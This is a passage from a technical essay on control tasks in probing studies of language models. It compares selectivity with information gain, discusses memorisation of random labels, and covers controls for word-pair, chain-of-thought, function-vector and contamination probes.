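The KL term is not negligible if the control probe has learned accidental patterns in its training data and applies them confidently to new examples. Suppose a coin toss determines each control label, but for each vector the probe gives one label a probability of about 79 per cent. Its KL term is 0.30 bits and its control loss is 1.30 bits. The table compares this probe with a less confident one, with all values in bits.

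| | Careful probe | Overfitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real-task loss | 0.479 | 0.519 |
| Control loss | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Estimated information | 0.541 | 0.781 |
| True information | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The overfitted probe has a higher loss on both tasks, yet its estimate is 0.24 bits higher. A researcher who picked the probe with the larger estimate would choose the worse one. The estimate can also be impossibly high. If the same probe gave one of the two random labels a probability of 90 per cent, its control loss would be 1.74 bits and its estimate about 1.22 bits, which is more than the real label's 1 bit of entropy.

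Each leftover KL term contains q, the distribution that the control probe has learned, which can differ between probes. The terms are therefore relevant to a ranking of probes unless they are all close to zero, although Zhu and Rudzicz call them irrelevant.

Pimentel and colleagues derived a lower bound on the gain that allows for this by subtracting the control probe's KL term. With random inputs and the same losses as for the overfitted probe, the bound is 0.781 − 0.30 = 0.481 bits, which is below the true gain of 0.531. Nobody knows the KL term of a type-level control, but Zhu and Rudzicz, like Pimentel and colleagues, selected control probes by validation loss, which helps to keep it small.

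On a completely random control, a probe minimises its expected loss by outputting the label frequencies. Careful selection on validation data therefore reduces the KL term towards zero, and the control loss approaches the same constant for every probe. If the selection is less careful, the control loss varies between probes because of overfitting. Subtracting the control loss does not improve a ranking of the probes in either case. This applies only to completely random controls, because a type-level control loss also depends on how well a probe memorises words.

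Large KL terms occur in practice. One probe in *Cosine Misleads* answered 66 per cent of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its loss of 1.307 was higher than the answers' entropy of 1.267. These figures are apparently in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By Fano's inequality, 66 per cent accuracy leaves at most 1.01 nats of uncertainty about the answer. Sampling error aside, the KL term was therefore at least 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits. This probe was trained on real labels, but a similar probe could overfit random labels just as badly.

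Accuracy doesn't have this problem. A probe that gives one side of a fair coin a probability of 79 per cent is right half the time, and so is a probe that gives it 58 per cent. So overfitting can't inflate selectivity measured in percentage points when the labels are completely random and balanced.

### Why held-out accuracy stays at chance

When every example has its own random label, a probe can only guess the labels of new examples. With ten equally common labels, its expected accuracy on them is 10 per cent, however much it has memorised.

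Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained whole networks instead of probes and drew a random label for each image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained without weight decay or random cropping.

| Network | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
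|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks memorised nearly every random label, but this made little difference to their test accuracy. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still disagree substantially on unseen inputs.

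A probe that separated shuffled classes perfectly in training would still score at chance on new examples, so low accuracy on a shuffled control doesn't show whether the probe separated them. *Knowing Before Answering* nevertheless takes its low control accuracy as a sign that the probe isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes". The result is still good evidence that the real labels are related to the vectors.

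Hewitt and Liang's control makes memorisation visible because all tokens of a word share a label. Suppose "cat" occurs three times in the training sentences and once in a held-out sentence:

| | Labels in training | Label in the held-out sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One label per word type | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| One label per token | 10, 37, 4 | 22 |

A probe can use memorised labels from the first row, but not the second, to predict the held-out token's label. If each token had been given its own random label, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and their larger probes would all have scored at chance, so the control would not have distinguished them.

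*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) argues that, for contextual representations, training and test sentences unavoidably share much of their vocabulary, because a network needs whole sentences to compute the representations. A researcher could score only the words that never occurred in training, but these are mostly rare and don't represent the language well. The paper therefore recommends using the full test set and measuring how much the probe memorises.

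No control task can both satisfy the equivalence argument and measure memorisation by held-out accuracy. The equivalence argument requires I(C;R) to be zero. Held-out accuracy can reveal memorisation only if a new token's vector helps to predict its control label, which means that I(C;R) is above zero. None of the papers in the dispute states this conflict, but it follows from their definitions.

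### Training accuracy as a measure of complexity

With completely random labels, a researcher can still measure memorisation on the training set. This is closely related to Rademacher complexity, a quantity from learning theory. For n inputs x₁ to xₙ, let every σᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let h range over the classifiers that a given kind of model can represent:

Rademacher complexity = average over random σ of the largest possible value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

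The sum counts +1 for every label the classifier gets right and −1 for every label it gets wrong. If the best classifier gets a share a of the labels right, the value is 2a − 1. A model that can fit any labelling has a complexity of 1, and one that gets 75 per cent right on average has 0.5. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) estimates this quantity empirically by training on random labels. The estimate can be too low, because training may not find the best classifier.

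Many probes are large enough to reach the maximum in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Pimentel and colleagues' English part-of-speech data has 203,762 training tokens, and multilingual BERT's vectors each have 768 numbers, so about 408,000 parameters would be enough. A probe on these vectors with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 784,000 weights.

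In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues used training accuracy on token-level shuffled labels as the complexity axis of their Pareto frontier. They measured it for 50 architectures per language, task and representation, with up to five hidden layers and between 32 and 1,024 hidden units. They also trained the same architectures on the real labels to measure each one's accuracy on the real task. On part-of-speech and dependency labels, architectures that memorised relatively little were about as accurate as those that memorised more.

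This measure depends on the representation as well as the probe. If a shuffle gives two tokens of "love" different labels, a probe can memorise both on BERT but not on static vectors such as fastText's. The same architecture may therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT. *Pareto Probing* doesn't discuss this, but it could affect comparisons between the frontiers of static and contextual vectors.

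### Shuffling the sentences too

The second measure in *Pareto Probing*, called "fully shuffled", randomises the inputs as well as the labels. Pimentel and colleagues scramble the order of the words and let BERT compute new vectors from the scrambled text. They aim to measure memorisation when the probe can't use syntactic patterns in the input. Comparing the two measures should then show how well a kind of probe suits the structure of real sentences. Scrambling doesn't change static vectors, so this comparison is possible only for contextual ones.

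The two measures could differ even though both use random labels. To memorise the labels, a probe has to tell its inputs apart and map each one to an arbitrary label. The arrangement of the vectors can make this easier or harder, and making the labels independent of the vectors doesn't determine that arrangement.

In the experiments, the effect depended on the task. For part-of-speech and dependency labels, the areas under the frontiers (the Pareto hypervolumes) differed by at most 0.02 between the two measures, for all models and languages tested. For full dependency parsing in English, the probes memorised much less when the input was scrambled. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps it arises because a parsing probe has to pick out one word among all the words of a sentence, rather than just recognise a vector or a pair of vectors, and this may be harder when BERT has processed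 the words in a meaningless order.

Structure doesn't always make memorisation easier. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks began to fit random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels, although *Pareto Probing* cites this work for the claim that networks can use structured input, such as real images, to memorise labels more easily. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are further apart, while photographs from the same category resemble one another and are therefore harder to give unrelated labels. The same could happen with word vectors if nouns lie close together and a shuffle gives them different labels. Shuffled labels on real vectors and real labels on noise vectors would then produce different training accuracies, and possibly different KL terms, although both controls are completely random.

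## Do the two criteria rank probes alike in practice?

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested their argument by training probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranking them by selectivity and by gain. They reported that the two criteria "highly agree", but the correlations between the two rankings are only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### The experiment

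The probes were multilayer perceptrons that predicted parts of speech from multilingual BERT's vectors in English, French and Spanish. The sentences came from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, and the labels from spaCy, an automatic tagger. For each combination of settings, Zhu and Rudzicz trained one probe on the real task, one on random labels and one on random embeddings. They kept the version of each probe with the lowest validation loss and averaged the test results over four random seeds. The 10,000 combinations required about 120,000 training runs.

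Besides network size, they varied the learning rate (six values), the weight decay (four values) and the maximum number of training steps (seven values, from 1,500 to no limit). They estimated that 24,000 steps are about four passes through the data, so the shortest runs stopped after about a quarter of a pass.

They recorded four criteria for each combination: the difference in accuracy and the difference in loss, each with random labels and with random inputs. Selectivity is the accuracy difference with random labels, and gain is the loss difference with random inputs. The last three columns of the table give Spearman rank correlations.

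| Language | Tags | Training tokens | Selectivity and gain | Random labels: accuracy and loss | Random inputs: accuracy and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 177,000 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 15 | 303,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 16 | 341,000 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

### What a rank correlation of 0.16 looks like

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the probes. If d is the difference between a probe's two ranks and n is the number of probes, then, without ties,

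ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with six probes:

| Probe | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by selectivity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank by gain | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14, which is close to the value for Spanish. The probe with the highest gain ranks second to last by selectivity.

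In a list of 10,000 probes, a correlation of 0.16 means that a probe's two ranks typically differ by about 3,700 places (the root mean square), compared with about 4,100 for unrelated rankings. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the two criteria agree on which of two randomly chosen probes is better about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. About 16 per cent of the top tenth by one criterion would also be in the top tenth by the other, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

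With thousands of probes, even a correlation this small is probably not due to chance. But someone who picked a probe by selectivity would learn very little about how it ranks by gain.

### The yardstick

Zhu and Rudzicz base their claim of high agreement on the last two columns of the results table, which compare accuracy with loss for the same control and which they call "very strong baselines". The correlations in these columns are only between 0.06 and 0.18, although one would expect accuracy and loss to rank probes similarly. Matching these baselines therefore shows that selectivity and gain agree about as well as two other pairs of criteria that hardly agree.

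The paper doesn't explain why accuracy and loss agree so little. Overconfidence may be one reason, because it can give an accurate probe a high loss, and some probes in *Cosine Misleads* have high losses.

The table shows no sign that switching controls makes the rankings diverge more than changing the score alone does. Selectivity and gain differ in both the control and the score, while the random-label comparison changes only the score. Yet selectivity and gain agree slightly better than the two random-label scores do in all three languages.

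The derivation expresses both criteria in terms of losses, so the natural test is to correlate the loss difference for random labels with the loss difference for random inputs. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded both differences but did not report this correlation, which could be close to 1 even though the published correlations are close to 0. They also did not report how either criterion correlates with the plain loss on the real task, which would show whether using a control changes the choice of probe.

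### Which kind of randomness they tested

It also matters whether they drew the control labels and embeddings once per word type or separately for each token. Neither version of the paper makes this clear, but the published one links to the code, which should show which they did.

If the draw was per token, the experiment used the completely random controls that the derivation assumes. The control losses should then be nearly the same for every well-fitted probe, and all three columns of correlations should be close to the correlation between accuracy and loss on the real task. The English correlations are fairly close together, but the Spanish correlations range from 0.06 to 0.14.

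If the draw was per word type, the experiment tested controls like those in the two earlier papers, which are not independent in the required sense. Smaller probes generally did better on both criteria, as one would expect if larger probes were better at memorising the controls. This is slight evidence that the draw was per word type. If each token had its own label, memorising wouldn't help on new sentences, so larger probes would have no such disadvantage unless they overfitted.

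### The rules of thumb

The better evidence for agreement is that both criteria lead to much the same advice on how to train a probe. Zhu and Rudzicz found three such rules:

- Stopping before 24,000 steps can make a probe worse, while training for longer brings little improvement.
- Smaller probes are generally better, but not the smallest. Probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than simpler ones.
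- A small weight decay, such as 0.01, is better than a large one.

Selectivity set the simplest probes apart more clearly than gain did, but the two criteria ranked probes of different sizes similarly. The same was true with fastText vectors instead of BERT's, although smaller probes did not always score better than larger ones there.

These rules could hold despite the low correlations, because several of the plots behind them show only some of the probes. For the weight decay plots, for example, Zhu and Rudzicz chose the learning rate with the highest accuracy for each configuration, while the correlations cover every learning rate. The criteria may agree fairly well on properly tuned probes and poorly on the rest. A correlation for the tuned probes alone would have tested this.

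The two criteria also agree partly because both include the probe's performance on the real task. A setting that ruins this performance lowers both, whatever the controls measure. Even if every probe scored the same on the control, both criteria would still favour sufficient training.

### How other researchers received the result

In his review of probing, Belinkov cites the paper for the claim that the two criteria are almost equivalent in practice as well as in theory. The correlations don't support the claim about practice. The rules of thumb support it somewhat, but it would be more accurate to say that the two criteria lead to similar training advice.

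Nobody seems to have published a replication or correction of the experiment by December 2026. The closest thing to an independent test is Li and colleagues' study of prompting, which used two kinds of control to compare three probing methods on GPT-2. The table ranks the methods by how far their accuracy on real tags exceeds each control score, in percentage points.

| Method | Minus accuracy on random labels | Rank | Minus accuracy on a random network | Rank |
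|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 40.8 | 1 | 50.7 | 2 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 24.4 | 2 | 46.1 | 3 |
| Prompting | 19.8 | 3 | 81.1 | 1 |

The rank correlation is −0.5. Three methods are too few for a general conclusion, and Zhu and Rudzicz did not test a random network as a control. But the example shows that randomising the labels and altering the inputs can lead to opposite choices.

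The researchers who proposed the two controls have largely moved on to other measures. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) writes that subtracting the control accuracy "in retrospect is a bit of a kludge" and that only conditional probing found the right approach. He still defends the finding that complex probes can mislead. Pimentel and Cotterell replaced the gain with a measure that depends on the amount of data.

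Recent work uses parts of both approaches without treating them as interchangeable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* credits Zhu and Rudzicz with connecting the two accounts by decomposing the loss. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses shuffled labels alongside two restricted inputs: hidden states compressed to 64 features and short character sequences from the text. It calls the results "complementary evidence" because the shuffled labels test whether the vectors are related to the labels at all, while the restricted inputs test how well a probe could do with simpler input.

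### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would vary separately what the researcher randomises and whether the draw is per word type or per token. This gives four controls:

| | Random labels | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per word type | Every "cat" has the same random label | Every "cat" has the same random vector |
| One draw per token | Each "cat" has its own random label | Each "cat" has its own random vector |

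Earlier studies have used three of these controls. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random label. Pimentel and colleagues gave each word type a single vector, either fastText or one-hot in their main controls and random in an additional test. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues shuffled labels between tokens, though they measured accuracy on the training set. The fourth control should use newly drawn vectors rather than shuffled BERT vectors, because shuffling the vectors can produce exactly the same pairs as shuffling the labels, which would make the two controls agree automatically.

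All comparisons should use the loss in bits on the same held-out sentences. Every criterion includes the real-task loss, which would make even two unrelated controls seem to agree. To avoid this, the researcher should either use real-task probes with different seeds for each criterion or also compare the control losses on their own.

The ranking should include only probes that someone might choose, such as those whose validation loss on the real task is within 5 per cent of the best. Such probes can still differ greatly on type-level controls, as Hewitt and Liang's tagging probes with ten and with 1,000 hidden units did.

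Some good probes will perform too similarly to rank. Zhu and colleagues say that a comparison can "collapse" when two set-ups perform almost identically, for example within 0.5 per cent, in which case more data doesn't help. To detect this, they suggest repeating the comparison on different subsets of the data. Pairs of probes whose order keeps changing across subsets should not count for or against agreement between the two criteria.

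A better yardstick than accuracy against loss would be how well each criterion correlates with itself when the researcher repeats the experiment with a new random draw and new seeds. If that correlation were only 0.2 for both selectivity and gain, the 0.16 between them would be close to the highest value one could expect, but if it were 0.9 for both, 0.16 would be clear evidence of disagreement. Zhu and Rudzicz ran four seeds but used a single draw, so we can't tell from their results how much the draw matters. *Refit the Probe* used ten shuffles for its control.

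The spread across draws is also useful for comparing controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used one control with random labels and one with random directions in the vector space, and found that the two differed more in spread than in average. It therefore measured each result relative to the spread of its own control.

The experiment would be feasible, taking about nine days per language on one T4 graphics card. Each language would need 8,000 control probes (200 combinations of settings, four controls and ten draws) and 2,000 real-task probes (ten seeds per combination). The estimate assumes four passes through the data per probe, at the roughly 20 seconds per pass that Zhu and Rudzicz report for a T4.

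For the draws per token, the theory predicts that both controls will rank the probes almost exactly as the real-task loss does, as long as the control probes don't overfit. If the rankings differ even without overfitting, the leftover KL terms matter in practice.

When the random labels or vectors are drawn once per word type, the theory doesn't predict whether the two criteria will rank probes alike. Selectivity in bits and gain will agree if the probes that are bad at memorising random labels are also bad at learning to predict tags from random word vectors. If the two type-level controls agree with each other more than with the token-level controls, then whether the draws are made per word type or per token matters more than whether the labels or the inputs are randomised.

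The two criteria could agree perfectly and both pick the wrong probe. A researcher could test for this by repeating the experiment on artificial vectors with a known distribution of labels, as in the example of "love" with two vector values. The researcher could then calculate the true mutual information and every KL term, and check which criterion selects the probe whose estimate is closest to the true value.

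## What a control should keep fixed when the property is not about single words

Each control tests the null hypothesis that some uninteresting explanation accounts for a probe's whole score. The explanation depends on what the researcher randomises and what stays the same. Assigning a random label to each token tests only whether the real labels are related to the vectors at all. Assigning a random label to each word type tests whether the real labels are easier to predict than arbitrary labels for the same words.

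Assigning a random label to each word type suits part-of-speech tagging because a word's identity is the most likely shortcut to its tag. It makes less sense for a property of whole sentences, such as the tense of the main verb. Most sentences occur only once, so memorising a label for each training sentence doesn't help a probe with new ones. Belinkov noted that control tasks suit word-level properties and that it is "less clear" how to apply the idea to sentences. Researchers have had to decide for themselves what should replace the word type.

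### Several labels per word, and pairs of words

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, probed single words but predicted many labels at once. A Hebrew pronoun, for example, can be third person, singular and feminine. For their control, they gave each word type random features, drawing each feature separately at its frequency in the training data. If 4 tokens in 100 are feminine, each word type has a 4 per cent chance of being labelled feminine.

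This roughly preserves how common each feature is, but not which features occur together, so a word could get a tense and a grammatical case that never combine in the real language. The unrealistic combinations make little difference to a linear probe like theirs, which in effect predicts each feature separately. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the real combinations, and the random ones would be harder for it to learn. A fairer control for such a probe would give each word the complete set of features of another, randomly chosen word.

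In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to identify the smallest phrase that contains both words in a pair, such as the noun phrase that contains "luxury" and "maker". They extended the random labels from single words to pairs, which shows how well a probe can memorise pairs. They also trained probes on only one of the two words, to check whether one word was enough to predict the answer.

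Probes might also use meaning as a shortcut, because words that belong together in meaning often belong together in grammar. To test for this, Arps and colleagues kept the labels but replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the sentences with others that had the same part of speech and grammatical relations. In one sentence, "will join the board" became "ca succeed either board". Probes on four language models still did well on the altered sentences, which is good evidence that they did not depend on the sentences making sense.

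Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, simply permuted the labels instead. Their probe received the vectors of two countries and had to predict whether they share a border. Its accuracy was 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the language model. With permuted labels, its average accuracy over ten repetitions was between 49 and 52 per cent.

The permutation rules out luck, but the probe may still be using only one of the two countries. Iceland has no land borders, so its vector alone is enough to answer "no" for every pair that includes it. China has many neighbours, so "yes" is a better guess for China than for most countries. A probe that receives only one country, like the single-word probes of Arps and colleagues, would show how well this shortcut works. Another option would be to shuffle the borders while keeping each country's real number of neighbours.

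### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* examined the hidden states, one vector per token, that the model computes while writing this reasoning. The researchers took a hidden state from the chain and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

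AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random recovering state higher than a random failed one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Over 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Position offers a shortcut here. States early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could estimate a state's position and predict the success rate at that position. The study tested this with two controls. The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. An invented example with three questions and two positions shows the difference:

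| Position | Question | Real label | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | recovering | failed | recovering |
| 1 | B | recovering | failed | failed |
| 1 | C | failed | failed | recovering |
| 2 | A | failed | recovering | failed |
| 2 | B | failed | recovering | recovering |
| 2 | C | recovering | recovering | failed |

In the origin control, position determines the label completely, as the word type does in Hewitt and Liang's control. In the within-position control, two of the three states at position 1 are still recovering and one of the three at position 2, but which question they belong to is random. These are the study's average results, with selectivity as the difference in AUROC:

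| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. The low scores suggest that a linear probe can do this only roughly, and they show that this ability cannot fully explain the average results on real labels. The within-position control measures how well a probe can do using only the real success rates at each position, which is not very well. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, one per task and model, so the probes could distinguish recovering from failed states at the same position.

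One of the 50 probes, for Qwen on a causal judgement task, had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. Its AUROC on real labels was only 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across parts of the data, so we can conclude little from either selectivity value.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, selectivity was lower against the within-position control than against the origin control for both models. It was higher on the other 24 tasks. Position therefore seems to matter more for success on GSM8K than on most tasks, which a researcher using only the origin control would have missed.

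Neither control rules out shortcuts other than position. A probe might recognise easy questions, or tokens such as digits that tend to occur close to an answer. Both controls break the link between the labels and these cues, and between the labels and anything else that distinguishes states at the same position. Shuffling the labels within each question instead could test whether the probe relies on recognising easy questions.

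The study also applied probes trained on one task to the other tasks. The origin control is useless for this because the random position labels of different tasks are unrelated. The within-position control still works because success rates could vary along the chain in a similar way in both tasks. Its probes transferred with an AUROC of only 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, so a shared pattern across positions explains little of the real probes' transfer.

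### What a shuffle within groups measures

The within-position control has a simple interpretation in bits. Let P be the position, and suppose that the hidden state R reveals it. After the shuffle, the label depends on nothing but P, so a perfect control probe has a loss of H(T|P). A perfect probe on the real task has a loss of H(T|R). The difference is

H(T|P) − H(T|R) = I(T;R|P),

the information that the state provides about the label beyond its position.

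A control function c that reduces the vector to its position, so that c(R) = P, leads to the same quantity, since the gain I(T;R|c(R)) is then I(T;R|P). Random labels and altered inputs can therefore measure the same thing without complete randomisation, provided that both preserve the same information. With trained probes, the two measurements again differ by KL terms, as in Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation.

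The invented example shows how much the choice of control matters. Suppose positions 1 and 2 are equally common, and two thirds of the states at position 1 are recovering, compared with one third at position 2. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.918 bits once the position is known. A perfectly fitted probe that uses only the position has a loss of 0.918 bits on the real task. The table gives its selectivity in bits against three perfectly fitted control probes.

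| Control | Control loss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all states | 1 | 0.082 |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 0.918 | 0 |
| One random label per position | 0 | −0.918 |

Only the shuffle within positions gives this probe a selectivity of zero, which is the right result if the question is what the state contains besides its position. The complete shuffle counts accuracy that comes from position as selectivity. One random label per position produces a negative value because a perfect probe learns all of those labels. In the actual study, the origin control gave mostly positive values because the linear probes were far from perfect at learning the random labels.

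### New inputs and common answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors. Researchers compute such a vector from examples of a task and add it to a model's hidden states to make the model perform that task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf tested whether a probe could decode the right answer from the same models' hidden states when no vector was added. The study covered 12 tasks and six models, and each input, such as a country's name, appeared in eight differently worded prompts.

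In the control, each input had a random answer from the same task that stayed the same across all eight prompts, much like one random label per word type. But Nadaf kept all of an input's prompts together in either the training data or the test data, so memorised answers could not help on the test. The control therefore shows how well a probe can do by learning which answers are common, rather than how much it can memorise.

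This mattered for a task about the colours of objects. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked guesses. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could list nearly all of them without using its input. The probes scored 82 to 88 per cent on the real colours and 88 to 99 per cent on the random ones. Without this comparison, Nadaf would have concluded that all six models' hidden states reveal an object's colour. On the first letters of words, by contrast, the probe for one version of Gemma scored 91 per cent with real answers and 35 per cent with random ones.

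Nadaf also counted 591 probes with almost perfect training scores. Of these, 165 generalised, scoring at least 50 per cent on new inputs, and 426 scored below 10 per cent, which Nadaf describes as a collapse to memorisation. This is a useful warning about training scores, but it does not depend on the random answers, because the test scores on real answers are enough to show that the 426 probes did not generalise.

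Memorisation may not be the whole explanation either. On past tenses, no model's best probe scored above 6 per cent. Yet when Nadaf applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate states, the right answer was among the top ten in 63 to 100 per cent of cases at the best layer. Nearly every past-tense form belongs to a single verb, so the probe had probably never seen the test answers during training. Splitting the data by input prevents a probe from reusing memorised answers, but can also make a task nearly impossible when each input has its own answer.

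### Differences between two sets of texts

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. One way to look for contamination is to train a probe to distinguish the model's hidden states for suspect questions from those for reference questions it has not seen. But the two sets may differ in topic, length or style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier with no access to the model could separate such sets because their texts came from different periods.

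Random labels don't help with this problem, since they remove the differences in style along with any trace of memorisation. Braun keeps them as a check for errors. If a probe predicts random labels better than chance, information has leaked from the training data into the test data. To test the rival explanation, Braun adds the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, with inputs that include short character sequences, text length, punctuation and word vectors without context. This classifier works like a control function for whole texts, because it keeps their surface and leaves out what the model computed from them. The excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy.

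This subtraction was unreliable. In simulations without contamination, Braun tested the largest excess across all layers at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The actual rate was 3 per cent when the surface classifier had 96 features and 98.8 per cent when it had 1,200. With more features but the same number of examples, the classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues had a similar problem with one-hot vectors, where a control probe that learned poorly made the gain look large.

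Braun therefore compared the model's layers. If a probe scores 65 per cent on an early layer and 75 on a later one, subtracting the same baseline from both scores leaves the 10-point difference unchanged. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read from one layer to the next. To correct for this, Braun split the reference questions into two groups with different surface features and measured how well a probe could separate them at each layer. The model had seen neither group, so memorisation could not explain the result.

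A control can address the right rival explanation and still be too noisy to distinguish it from the real one. On real models, this correction varied more than the random-label results it was supposed to improve, with a standard deviation across splits 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. After Braun accounted for this extra variation, the only significant result changed from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745. The method did not detect contamination even in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated.

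### Changing what the network learns

All of these controls change the probe's data. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) instead changed the network's training data. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb to find out whether a high score means that the network needed tense for its task. Permuting the tense labels would not answer this, because it shows only whether the vectors contain information about tense.

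They instead built a control dataset in which every sentence has the same value of the property. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past, so tense can't help a network tell these pairs apart. For comparison, they trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows the probe's accuracy for one of four network designs, in per cent (chance is 50).

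| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across the four designs and three properties, the ordinary network scored higher in ten of twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.6 points. Memorising words can't explain the high scores, because the words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test data.

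Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting values, probing accuracy on tense for the same design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. The remaining 11 points above chance could reflect something the network picked up during training. In further experiments with artificial data, probes recovered a property from the networks with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the networks' task.

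The rules for selecting sentences agreed with the original tense labels in only 89 per cent of cases, so tense was not perfectly constant in the control dataset. The experiment shows that a probe would have scored about as high if tense had been nearly useless to the network. The score is therefore not evidence that the ordinary network needs tense, though the experiment doesn't show that the network ignored it either.

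### Choosing a control

*Understanding AI from the Inside* puts control-task baselines first in its list of standards for probing studies. To follow that advice, a researcher also has to decide what to leave unrandomised. The example of country borders shows how to do this:

1. Name the rival explanation. The probe may only recognise which countries have many neighbours.
2. Keep what this explanation needs. Each country keeps its vector and its number of neighbours.
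3. Randomise the rest. Shuffle which countries border each other, and repeat this several times.
4. Train a new probe after each shuffle and report both scores, because a difference of 10 points could come from 95 and 85 per cent or from 60 and 50. If there is a second rival explanation, such as that the probe recognises countries on the same continent, repeat the procedure with a control that preserves the number of borders within and between continents.
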